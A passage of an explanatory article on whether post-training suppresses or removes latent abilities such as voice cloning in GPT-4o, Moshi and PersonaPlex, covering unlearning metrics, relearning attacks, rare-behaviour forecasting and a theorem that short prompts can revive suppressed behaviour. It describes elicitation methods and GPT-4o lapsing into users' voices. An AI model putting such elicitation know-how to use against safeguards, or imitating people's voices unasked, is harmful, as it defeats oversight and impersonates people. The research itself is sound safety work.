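# Suppressing versus removing latent capabilities in multimodal models

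## What it means to suppress a capability and what it means to remove it

Large neural networks learn many abilities that nobody set out to teach them. A developer trains a network on a very large body of text, images or sound, with a general objective such as predicting what comes next, and the finished model can do things the developer does not want, such as reciting a private phone number or speaking in a stranger's voice. A *latent capability* is an ability that a model can show under some input, or after a small change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), whether or not it appears in normal use. Developers usually respond to unwanted abilities with *post-training*, a later and smaller round of training that shapes how the model behaves. Post-training can make an unwanted behaviour rare, but it may not remove the ability from the model. Whether it does is a central question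 in *machine unlearning*, the field that tries to make trained models behave as if they lacked certain data, knowledge or abilities.

Voice copying illustrates the difference between suppressing a capability and removing it. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Qwen openly released Qwen3-TTS, a family of speech models. Simon Willison's *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced* quotes the accompanying report, which lists "3-second voice cloning" among the models' abilities and gives a training set of more than 5 million hours of speech. Suppose a company builds a voice assistant on such a model and does not want it to imitate customers. It trains the model to answer only in one approved voice, and in tests the model does so. The assistant may have lost the mechanism that let it copy voices, or it may have kept all of it and now use it only for the approved voice. A tester who asks ordinary questions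 will hear the same thing in either case.

### Three kinds of change

*Suppression* makes a behaviour rare in normal use but leaves the ability in the model, where someone can restore it with little effort. *Removal* changes the model so that restoring the ability takes about as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. *Blocking* leaves the model unchanged and stops the behaviour from outside, for example with a classifier that checks the voice in each spoken reply and cuts the reply off if the voice is wrong.

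A filter protects only the system that includes it, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter must recognise Spiderman to catch pictures of him, so the system as a whole still holds the information even if the model does not. A voice filter can avoid this because it needs only a sample of the approved voice.

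Usage in the field varies. Bogen and colleagues reserve "removal" for taking particular items out of the training data, and they count filters as a form of output suppression. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods for language models by whether their designers intended erasure or only restraint. The main method in their erasure group is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted data, but they conclude that it mostly hides what its designers wanted to erase. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that much of what the field calls unlearning is something else. Their examples include lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling the model's internal representations, overwriting facts, training refusals, and putting filters around the model.

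Suppression is good enough for many products. Ren and colleagues suggest that it can take priority over removal in commercial use, and Yoon and colleagues accept it where the only goal is to control what users see. The difference between suppression and removal matters when people search hard for an input that triggers the behaviour, or when they can train the model themselves, as they can once a developer publishes the weights.

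### Rates, costs and the control model

Write $M$ for a model and $D$ for a distribution of inputs, meaning a stated way of drawing test cases (recorded customer calls, say). For an input $x$, let $p_M(x)$ be the probability that the model's output shows the behaviour. The rate of the behaviour is the average of that probability over the distribution:

$$r(M,D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,p_M(x)\,]$$

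We can't infer anything about the rate on a distribution $D'$ from a low rate on another distribution $D$ unless the two overlap. If no input is more than $k$ times as common under $D'$ as under $D$, then $r(M,D')\le k\,r(M,D)$, but $k$ can be enormous when $D'$ includes inputs that are rare under $D$.

In a hypothetical case, one call in a thousand has heavy background noise, and the assistant drifts into the caller's voice in 20 per cent of those calls and in none of the others. The rate over all calls is then 0.02 per cent, so a tester who samples a few hundred of them will probably see no drift.

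Removal needs a different quantity, because no rate shows what a little further training would bring back. Fix a training procedure and a test of the ability, and let $C(M)$ be the amount of training, counted in examples or steps, that $M$ needs before it passes the test. Let $M_u$ be the altered model and $M_c$ the *control model*, a comparable model that never had the ability. The cost ratio is

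$$\rho=\frac{C(M_u)}{C(M_c)}$$

A ratio near 1 indicates removal and a ratio near 0 indicates suppression. Values in between mean the ability is partly gone, and there is no natural cutoff between the two.

Two altered assistants, again with invented numbers, both show the 0.02 per cent rate above. Assistant A copies voices again after 200 training examples, and assistant B after 9,000. A control model of the same size, trained on data with only one speaker, needs 10,000. Dividing each assistant's count by the control's gives 0.02 for A and 0.9 for B, so the same rate can occur with suppression, as in A, or with something close to removal, as in B. If the control had needed only 250 examples, A's ratio would be 0.8, and its quick recovery would show little more than that voice copying is easy to teach.

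A capability that was never suppressed may well be easy to teach. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) starts from a model that generates video with sound but doesn't let users control whose voice speaks. The researchers added one linear layer and fine-tuned the model on a comparatively short schedule. On 674 test pairs of a speaker and a text, an enhanced version matched the reference voices more closely than five strong voice-cloning systems did. Such fast learning doesn't require that the capability was once suppressed, because a base model that already produces many different voices may lack only a way to choose among them.

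Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, show how misleading a relearning test can be without a control. They took image classifiers that ten unlearning methods had trained to stop recognising one class of object, and tried to restore the class by adjusting only the final layer, using only synthetic data. They ran the same procedure on a control model retrained from scratch without the class. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes, the control's accuracy on the missing class rose from 0 per cent to between 26 and 80 per cent, depending on the class, with an average of about 47 per cent. The features it had learned from the other 99 classes were good enough to pick out a new one.

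Comparison with the control distinguishes the unlearning methods. Models unlearned with Bad Teacher recovered to 97 per cent on average, far above the control's 47 per cent. Models unlearned with SalUn recovered to 36 per cent, which is below the control and so does not show that unlearning failed. Dehghani and colleagues subtract the control's score, whereas the cost ratio divides by it, but in both cases only recovery beyond the control is evidence that some of the capability remained.

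The result of this comparison can also vary by dataset. *UNO* (2025) reports a short relearning test on image generators, with 20 examples and 50 training steps. Every unlearned model regained less than the retrained control on handwritten digits but more on celebrity faces.

Researchers measure the cost of relearning in several ways. Some earlier studies timed it in seconds. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the error over the course of relearning instead:

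$$\mathrm{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\,(e_t-e^{*})$$

Here $e_t$ is the error on the forgotten data after $t$ training steps, and $e^{*}$ is the error of a model that has learned the data fully. A model that stays close to the right answers throughout training gets a low total even if it crosses a given threshold late. Tran and Woo also prove an upper limit on this total for plain gradient descent on a convex loss. The limit is the gap between the starting loss and its minimum, multiplied by the *condition number*, which measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. The more uneven the curvature, the more slowly gradient descent makes progress. This suggests that relearning can be delayed without erasing much, by leaving the weights at a point from which training is slow. A cost ratio well above 1 may therefore reflect an obstacle to training more than an absence of knowledge.

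### Retraining from scratch as the standard

Most unlearning research starts from a different yardstick. Let $T$ be the training data and $F$ the *forget set*, the items whose influence the model should lose; the rest is the *retain set*. The ideal result is the model that someone would get by training from scratch on $T$ without $F$. Because training involves chance, Yoon and colleagues state the exact version as an equality between two probability distributions over models:

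$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(M_T,F)\big)=\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Train}(T\setminus F)\big)$$

The approximate version allows a small distance between the two sides of the comparison. Few developers can run this comparison at full scale because retraining a frontier model costs too much. Yoon and colleagues accept stand-ins, such as a smaller retraining study or the last copy of the model saved before $F$ entered its training, as long as the researchers say what the stand-in can and cannot represent.

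Many papers call the retrained model the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues question that label, partly because retraining is expensive, but also because it excludes only items that someone can list, and the model generalises from whatever is left. A model that has learned how phone numbers look might still produce a number that was deleted from its training data. They also give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse on request even though its training data show the character only in personal photographs.

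Yoon and colleagues do not regard this as a defect. Unlearning concerns only the influence of $F$, so a correctly unlearned model should keep any ability that the remaining data also teach. This reply is consistent, but it shows why the standard suits documents better than abilities. Their hard case is a model whose developer trained it, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems. Stopping the model from repeating those solutions achieves little if they also made it better at mathematics in general. In that case one can at least identify $F$, but for voice copying it is hard to say what $F$ would be, because almost any recording of one person talking for a while helps to teach the skill.

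### How a speech model comes to imitate voices

Raw sound makes a very long sequence. An *audio codec* has an encoder that turns the sound into a shorter series of tokens and a decoder that turns tokens back into sound. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, a Microsoft system whose codec reduces ten seconds of audio from 240,000 samples to 750 time steps. Each step has eight codes, and each code is an entry in a table of 1,024. The earlier codes in a step carry broad properties such as who is speaking, and the later ones add fine detail.

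A language model then learns to predict the codes. For the first code at each step, VALL-E's objective has the same form as the one behind text models:

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(c_t\mid c_{<t},x)$$

where $x$ is the text, written as speech sounds, and $c_{<t}$ stands for all the audio codes so far. A second model fills in the other seven codes.

That formula has no term for the speaker's voice. But a recording mostly continues in the voice it began in, so the voice in the earlier codes helps to predict the later ones. Training on 60,000 hours of speech from more than 7,000 people therefore pushes the model towards picking up the voice from the earlier codes. Wang and colleagues did not mark any part of a training recording as a voice sample; any opening stretch acts as a prompt for the rest. Given three seconds of speech from someone who was not in the training data, VALL-E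 continues in that person's voice with no change to its weights, an ability called *in-context voice imitation*.

Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), in *AudioLM*, trained a model on recordings without transcripts, and it could continue a three-second prompt from an unfamiliar speaker in the same voice, with the same intonation and background noise. They also trained a version on the codec's tokens alone, without the tokens the full system uses for linguistic content. This version kept the speaker's identity and the recording conditions, but its speech was often close to babble. Removing voice imitation while keeping a model's other abilities would require the reverse, losing the voice and keeping the language.

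Training at a larger scale widens the range of tasks a model can do from a few examples. *MiMo-Audio* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2025) reports a model trained on next-token prediction with more than 100 million hours of speech. Given a few examples in its input, the model can convert one voice into another, a task that its training data did not contain.

By 2026 developers treated all this as ordinary. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026), a report on a system that generates spoken dialogue, says that autoregressive text-to-speech models, which produce one token at a time, "naturally support voice cloning by continuation". Its developers also explicitly trained the system to copy voices from reference recordings placed in a marked slot of the input. An appendix compares the two methods by *speaker similarity*, the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of two voices. Continuation scored 0.658 on a standard English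 test, against 0.608 for the marked slot. On the developers' own dialogue test, the marked slot did slightly better, with 0.723 against 0.711. Continuation, which comes from next-token prediction, did about as well overall as the method the developers trained explicitly. The comparison does not show how well continuation would work without that explicit training, though, because the same model had both kinds.

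How well a model can imitate a voice depends on how the voice reaches it. *MiMo-Audio* compares codecs by encoding English speech, decoding it again and measuring how similar the decoded voice is to the original. Its own codec scores 0.85, and GLM-4-Voice's codec, which uses about a ninth of the data rate, scores 0.12. A language model that works only on tokens like GLM-4-Voice's has very little information about the voice to copy. Other systems supply the voice separately from the audio, as a single vector called a speaker embedding. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (2026) notes that such a vector keeps a coarse identity but loses the local timbre and rhythm that an audio prompt preserves.

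This origin makes the skill awkward to remove from a voice assistant. Even an assistant with one approved voice has to keep that voice steady through a long reply, and an obvious way to do so is to continue the voice in the earlier audio. Post-training may therefore change which voice the model continues without removing its ability to continue a voice. In some incidents, GPT-4o, OpenAI's voice assistant, answered in its user's voice, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

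### A fact in the weights and a skill that works on the input

A phone number is a fact, and a model can hardly produce the right one reliably unless the digits are in its weights or its input. Voice copying is a skill, for which the weights hold a procedure and the input supplies the voice. The procedure doesn't depend on any one person's recordings, so deleting them leaves it intact. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a speech model was retrained without ten of its speakers, its similarity to them fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. The retrained model still copies all ten speakers, even though it counts as perfectly unlearned by the retraining standard.

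So the right control depends on what the developer wants to remove. A model retrained without the relevant documents is an adequate control for a fact, but a control for a skill has to lack that skill, and such models are hard to find. A speech model that can produce only one speaker could serve, but it will differ from the altered model in other ways too, and will probably be worse. A weak control learns slowly, which inflates the denominator of the ratio and makes suppression look more likely than it is.

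The boundary between facts and skills is somewhat blurred. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records, which removes the fact of that person's state of health. When a user supplies the person's age and address, the model infers the missing fact using a general skill it learned from data about similar people.

### Tests, from weakest to strongest

- **Ordinary sampling:** run the model on typical inputs and count how often the behaviour appears.
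- **Unusual inputs:** try rephrased requests, other languages, noisy audio and deliberately adversarial prompts.
- **Probes:** train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to see what information they still hold.
- **Brief fine-tuning against a control:** train the altered model and the control a little, and compare what recovery costs in each.

Ordinary sampling and tests on unusual inputs both estimate how often a behaviour appears, but on different input distributions. If the behaviour keeps appearing on unusual inputs, that is good evidence that the ability remains, but a long run of failures may only mean that nobody has found the right input. A probe can detect information that never reaches the output, but it doesn't show whether the model can use that information. Dehghani and colleagues argue that any test that trains on labelled examples of the forgotten class may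 teach the distinction anew, and this objection applies to probes too.

Stronger tests are more likely to suggest wrongly that unlearning failed. Ren and colleagues describe work on an attack that directly changes the numerical form of a language model's input, using values that no ordinary words would produce. The attack can draw out text that the model never saw in training, so its success does not show that unlearning failed. Yoon and colleagues therefore want recovery tests judged against the retrained reference, because knowledge that returns in the unlearned model but not in the reference was never removed.

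## GPT-4o: a voice assistant that sometimes spoke in its user's voice

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a single network that takes in text, images and sound and can answer in any of them. In voice mode, the same network works out the reply and produces its sound, without a separate speech synthesiser, in one of a few preset voices that OpenAI made with voice actors. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, disclosed that in rare cases during testing the model answered in the user's voice, although OpenAI had not intended this as a feature and the user had not asked for it.

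In the one recording OpenAI published, the model bursts out "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to that of the red teamer, a tester who looks for failures. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of the model from March to June 2024. OpenAI calls such incidents rare but does not say how many there were, or in how many conversations.

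In a footnote, OpenAI links some of the incidents to short, often inaudible messages, which users tend to send in noisy places, such as a car, or when they cough. It adds that live speech needs more turns than typed chat, and that those turns are more often cut short or malformed. This fits the previous section's account of voice imitation, in which a model trained to continue recordings carries on in whatever voice it has just heard. If a user's turn breaks off halfway, the input may resemble a recording of one person who hasn't finished speaking. OpenAI doesn't offer that explanation, though, and a link with some of the incidents doesn't establish it.

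### Training on one voice sample, and a check on the output

OpenAI changed the model in post-training and added a check outside it. Conversations with the assistant open with a system message, which the developer supplies and the user normally doesn't see. In post-training, this message included a sample of the approved voice, and the ideal reply in all the audio data was in that voice. Training on such examples pushes the model to take its voice from the system message rather than from the user.

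While the model is speaking, an outside classifier compares its output with the preset voice chosen for the conversation, and the system blocks the output if the two don't match. The post-training at most suppresses the model's ability to speak in other voices.

The post-training teaches the model which voice to copy rather than discouraging all copying. OpenAI counts producing a voice from a short clip as voice generation, and gives its own voice mode as an example of that ability. If OpenAI had removed the ability, the assistant could no longer have copied its voice from the sample in the system message.

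GPT-4o has only a few preset voices, so post-training might have stored each of them in the weights, with the sample serving as a label for a memorised voice. A developer could then, in principle, remove the general ability to imitate voices and keep the presets. The system card doesn't rule this out for GPT-4o, but OpenAI's later speech models accept new voices from customers, which memorised presets could not explain.

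OpenAI acknowledges that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model", and the company relies on the classifier to end the conversation when it happens. It calls the remaining risk minimal. That judgement covers the model and the classifier together, as users encounter them, so we can infer little from it about the model alone.

### What the classifier's figures leave out

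OpenAI scores the classifier on precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of real deviations it detected. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in a sample of other languages, roughly the 20 most widely spoken. Recall was 1.0 in both cases. The test material included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from its prompt, and various human recordings.

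The most important omission is the number of clips. If a classifier catches all 50 deviations in a test, its long-run miss rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. With 3,000 clips, the limit would be 0.1 per cent (the arithmetic is below). OpenAI also says that the system catches all "meaningful" deviations without defining the word. A reply that drifts gradually towards the user's voice is presumably harder to catch than one in a different preset voice, and the figures don't separate the two. They also don't show how much of the wrong voice a listener hears before the system cuts it off.

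The precision figure is hard to carry over to real use, because it depends on how common deviations were in the test. Let $\pi$ be the share of test clips that deviate and $f$ the false-alarm rate on the others. With perfect recall,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi}{\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

As an illustration, if half the clips deviated, a precision of 0.96 would imply a false-alarm rate of about 4.2 per cent. If we also assume that one real conversation in 10,000 contains a deviation, the classifier would wrongly interrupt more than 400 conversations for each one it rightly stopped. A product that wrongly cut off one conversation in 24 would be close to unusable, so the true false-alarm rate is probably far lower, and deviations were probably a small part of the test. OpenAI concedes that, outside English, the system disconnects more conversations than it may need to.

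All of these numbers measure the blocking. OpenAI does not report the rate of voice imitation before and after post-training, so readers can't tell how much the training suppressed it.

### Clean test speech and noisy calls

For most of its voice safety tests, OpenAI converted written questions to speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, played them to GPT-4o and scored a transcript of the reply. A transcript doesn't record which voice the model used, so testing for that required classifiers that analyzed the audio. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic questions may differ from real ones in intonation, background noise and cross-talk, and that the model might behave differently as a result.

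It also reports some evidence that this happens. Testers saw the model's safety behaviour weaken when the input audio was poor, noisy or echoing, and when someone interrupted the model, intentionally or not. OpenAI calls the evidence on audio quality anecdotal and gives no figures. The evidence also concerns safety behaviour in general, so it only weakly supports claims about voices, though it is consistent with the footnote about coughs and cars.

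If the tests use clean synthetic speech and the users are calling from cars, the two sets of inputs barely overlap. A low failure rate in the tests is then almost no evidence of a low rate in actual use, and running more clean tests wouldn't change that.

### Refusing to identify a speaker

OpenAI did publish a before-and-after comparison for a different voice ability, recognising who is speaking. It post-trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify someone by their voice. An early version correctly refused 83% of these requests, and the released version refused 98%. The model should still answer when the words themselves point to a person, for instance by naming Abraham Lincoln as the source when a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago". The share of these requests it answered correctly rose from 70% to 83%, so the higher refusal rate didn't come from refusing everything.

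An assistant doesn't need to match a celebrity's voice to a name to hold a conversation. Speaker identification is also closer to a stored fact than voice copying is, since the name has to come from somewhere other than the recording. This makes it a better candidate for removal, but OpenAI reports only refusal training. The 0.98 measures how often the model declines, not whether the network could still recognise the voice, and a reply that fails to refuse may also name the wrong person.

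The significance of the remaining 2 per cent also depends on how it is spread across requests. If every request had the same independent 2 per cent chance of being answered, someone who asked 35 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one answer. The average would be the same if the model always refused 98 per cent of the test requests and never refused the rest. In that case, repeating a refused request would never work, but rewording it might work the first time.

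### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose for now that every conversation has the same small chance $p$ of producing the unwanted voice, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ were one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of showing the behaviour, so the testers would almost certainly not see it. A million conversations would produce about ten incidents on average, and at least one would be practically certain.

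The same formula shows how much a clean test proves. After $n$ conversations without an incident, the largest $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would have produced a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about $-3$. A thousand conversations without drift show only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The hypothetical assistant in the previous section drifted into the caller's voice in 0.02 per cent of calls. Lowering the bound to that level would take 15,000 consecutive calls without drift.

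More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). Dictation involves no spoken reply, so we assume 100 million voice conversations a week. If the model used the wrong voice in one conversation in a million, that would happen 100 times a week. To show by sampling that the expected number is below one a week, OpenAI would need about 300 million test conversations in which the model never used the wrong voice.

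Adding a classifier as a second layer reduces the number of deviations that get through. If we assume that the model deviates in one conversation in a million and the classifier misses one deviation in 100, about one deviation a week gets through. This estimate holds only if the classifier catches deviations in real calls as reliably as those in its test set.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test cases

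Some conversations carry more risk than others, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to learn more from a small test. It estimates an *elicitation probability* for each query, which is the chance that a reply to that query shows the behaviour (the previous section's $p_M(x)$). This can be estimated by sampling many replies to the same query. A model that refuses a query on the first attempt may still show the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts, which an ordinary pass-or-fail test would almost never reveal.

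With one reply to each of $n$ queries, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p_M(x_i)\big)$$

The riskiest queries often contribute most of it, and a larger sample of queries will contain riskier ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the top scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are:

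$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q(n)+b$$

Here $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten points and extend the line to larger $n$.

Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from $-4$ to $-3$, so it is multiplied by 0.75. A straight line in $\psi$ means that every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by 0.75 again. The next values are $-2.25$ and about $-1.69$, so the forecast is 0.56 per cent for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2.1 per cent for the riskiest in 100,000.

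To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against samples of 10,000 to 90,000, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was larger, about 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also gave underestimates 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they reassure developers who have a problem.

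The method would have to be adapted to sound to cover voice imitation, since Jones and colleagues worked only with text. A tester could play the same recording to the model many times and score how close each reply comes to the speaker's voice, which would give a continuous measure even if no reply was an obvious imitation. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of their test sets, whereas going from 1,000 test conversations to 100 million weekly ones requires five. They assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. If the trigger is road noise and the test recordings have none, the ten highest scores will not reflect its effect.

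Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, and most of the samples are for queries that almost never fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses this by searching adaptively among the model's internal activations, because text is discrete and hard to vary in small steps. Its estimates for individual queries could be used as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

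### Whether a prompt can bring out what remains

Forecasts of this kind assume that nobody adapts their questions to the model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) consider people who do. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, they argue that if training has made a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will make it common again, and that the prompt need not be long.

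They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything. A prompt $s$ shifts the weights by Bayes' rule, in favour of whichever source was more likely to produce it:

$$\frac{w_-(s)}{w_+(s)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

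The main assumption is that the two sources stay distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from $P_-$ must raise the logarithm of the last ratio by more than some fixed amount $\beta$ on average. The odds of the bad source then grow roughly like $\alpha e^{\beta n}$ after $n$ sentences, and it takes over at around $n=\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from $-1$ (bad) to $+1$ (good), and require that $P_-$ average no better than some negative score $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. They prove that a prompt exists which brings the whole model's average below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

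$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The weight $\alpha$ appears only inside a logarithm. With assumed values of one in 100 million for $\alpha$, 5 for $\beta$ and 0.1 for $\epsilon$, the formula gives 4.4 sentences, so five are enough. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add less than 1.5 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to display an undesirable trait and fed the copy's sentences to the unmodified chat model. They estimated a takeover point of about three sentences from the early part of the resulting curve, and the chat model's behaviour did change at around that length. A system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. In the base model,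 before safety training, the estimate of $\beta$ was a fifth as large. They conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

The theorem requires a positive $\alpha$, but almost any language model meets this condition, because language models normally give every possible output some probability, however tiny. This includes a control model that never had the ability. The control lacks a coherent bad source that keeps behaving badly once a prompt has favoured it. One could still write the control as a mixture with such a source, but $\alpha$ would have to be so small that the prompt the theorem guarantees might be too long for the model's input. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption that $P_-$ is a real and lasting part of the model, and whether that is true of a given model is the question in dispute between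 suppression and removal.

The proof also has practical limits. It builds the prompt by sampling from $P_-$, which an attacker doesn't have, although the fine-tuned copy worked well enough as a substitute in these experiments. It covers only the next sentence of output and assumes a reliable score for every sentence. Sampling several replies and choosing the highest-scoring one adds little protection, because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. But the proof doesn't cover a separate classifier that can stop the output, as OpenAI's does.

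In GPT-4o, $P_+$ would loosely correspond to speech in the approved voice, and $P_-$ to speech that continues in the user's voice. The voice sample in the system message favours the first. A user's turn that stops mid-sentence might favour the second, which would explain how an accidental input could have an effect that Wolf and colleagues needed a constructed prompt to produce. They tested only text models, so the comparison is just an analogy.

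### What makers of later voice models disclose

OpenAI's later publications on its voice models say less about imitation than the 2024 card. *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) presents a speech model for outside developers. It says that preset voices help stop malicious users from impersonating people, and refers readers to an earlier announcement for more on safety. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) launched the successor, GPT-Realtime-2, in May. Its safety section covers classifiers for harmful content and rules against deception but doesn't mention preset voices or imitation.

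In July 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default voice model with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI had linked some of the GPT-4o incidents to cut-off turns. These may matter less now that GPT-Live doesn't wait for separate turns, but the company has published no figures on this. OpenAI says in its launch post that GPT-Live uses predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating a real person's voice.

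OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes red teaming of the model without any system-level protections, which is closer to a test of the model itself than anything in the 2024 card. The first round used a version with no safety training. Testers covered impersonation, and OpenAI lists voice cloning and impersonation among the areas that were "policy-compliant by default". OpenAI doesn't explain the phrase, but it most likely means that testers tried to get the model to imitate voices and it didn't, even before any training against it. The card doesn't report how many attempts testers made or how often they succeeded.

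GPT-Live can, however, speak in a copied voice. OpenAI's developer documentation explains how approved customers can create a voice for it from a sample of 10 to 60 seconds and a recording of the same speaker giving consent. According to the documentation, "The model copies exactly what you give it", including pauses and habits. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, had already announced wider access to custom voices and advertised new versions of OpenAI's speech models as more faithful to the original sample.

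The red-teaming result and the product feature are compatible if the model can take its voice only from a recording that a customer registers in advance. It apparently doesn't copy the voice of whoever is talking to it. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-Live receives the registered voice as input audio or in some other form, so outsiders can't tell whether this is the same capability that made GPT-4o sometimes speak in its user's voice. OpenAI has made voice copying a paid feature and controls it through customer approval and consent checks.

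Other companies also sell voice cloning. xAI's *Custom Voices* clones a voice from a short clip for use in the company's speech-to-speech service, and Microsoft lets its customers' users replicate their own voices from a short sample. Because there is a market for this capability, developers have a commercial reason to keep it in their models.

A relearning test requires a model's weights, so outsiders cannot run one on GPT-4o or GPT-Live. Moshi is an open speech model, so researchers can run the test on it, and its developers have also tested how well it keeps to its own voice.

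## Moshi and PersonaPlex: voice copying after a short fine-tuning run

Moshi is a voice assistant that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, along with its weights. It is *full-duplex*, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. Kyutai trained it to speak in a single voice. In January 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA released PersonaPlex, a version of Moshi that can copy a voice from a short recording. The fine-tuning for NVIDIA's main published results took six hours. Either Moshi's weights still contained the ability to copy voices, or the model learned it from NVIDIA's data, and the published results don't show which.

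### Two audio channels and four rounds of training

Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, describe a system built around Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters. An audio codec called Mimi turns each second of sound into 12.5 time steps of eight codes each. Moshi works on two streams of these codes in parallel, one for its own speech and one for the user's, and on a text stream with the words of its own speech. Leaving aside a short delay between some of the codes, the model estimates

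$$p(W_s, A_s, A'_s \mid W_{<s}, A_{<s}, A'_{<s})$$

where $W_s$ is the text at step $s$, $A_s$ is Moshi's own audio and $A'_s$ is the user's. During training the model has to predict all three. In a live conversation it generates only the text and its own audio, and the microphone supplies the user's side.

This layout may avoid one suspected cause of the GPT-4o incidents. A user's unfinished sentence is on a different channel from Moshi's reply, so Moshi can continue its own channel without continuing the user's sentence.

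Kyutai trained the speech model in four rounds:

1. The first round used 7 million hours of audio, most of it English speech, with everyone in a recording on the same stream.
2. The second used the same collection, after software had worked out who was speaking when. One speaker, picked at random, went on Moshi's channel and everyone else went on the other.
3. The third used 2,000 hours of telephone calls, again with a randomly chosen speaker on Moshi's channel.
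4. The last used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue. Moshi's side always had the same voice, while the user's voice changed from one example to the next.

Moshi got its own voice only in the last round of training. In the two rounds before that, its channel carried many different people's voices, which trained the model to continue whichever voice was already there, much as VALL-E was trained. The last round still included some of this training, because the user's voice varied and the model had to predict it too.

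Kyutai produced the synthetic dialogue with a text-to-speech model that shares Moshi's first round of training but was trained differently afterward. This model can copy a voice from an audio sample at the start of its input, and Kyutai used it to give Moshi's side of the dialogue the voice of one actor, who had recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles. According to Kyutai's code repository, *Moshi* (2024), the two released versions of Moshi have synthetic voices instead, a male one called Moshiko and a female one called Moshika.

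The single voice was partly a safety measure. Kyutai's *Model Card for Moshi* gives the reason as "to avoid impersonation".

### How often Moshi drifted towards the other speaker

Défossez and colleagues tested whether Moshi would slip into its user's voice. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker, and used a speaker-verification model to compute a voice embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech. They then compared each segment with the first thing Moshi had said and with the first thing the other speaker had said. Write $v_t$ for the embedding of a later Moshi segment, $v_1$ for Moshi's first segment and $u_1$ for the other speaker's first segment. A segment counts as a lapse if

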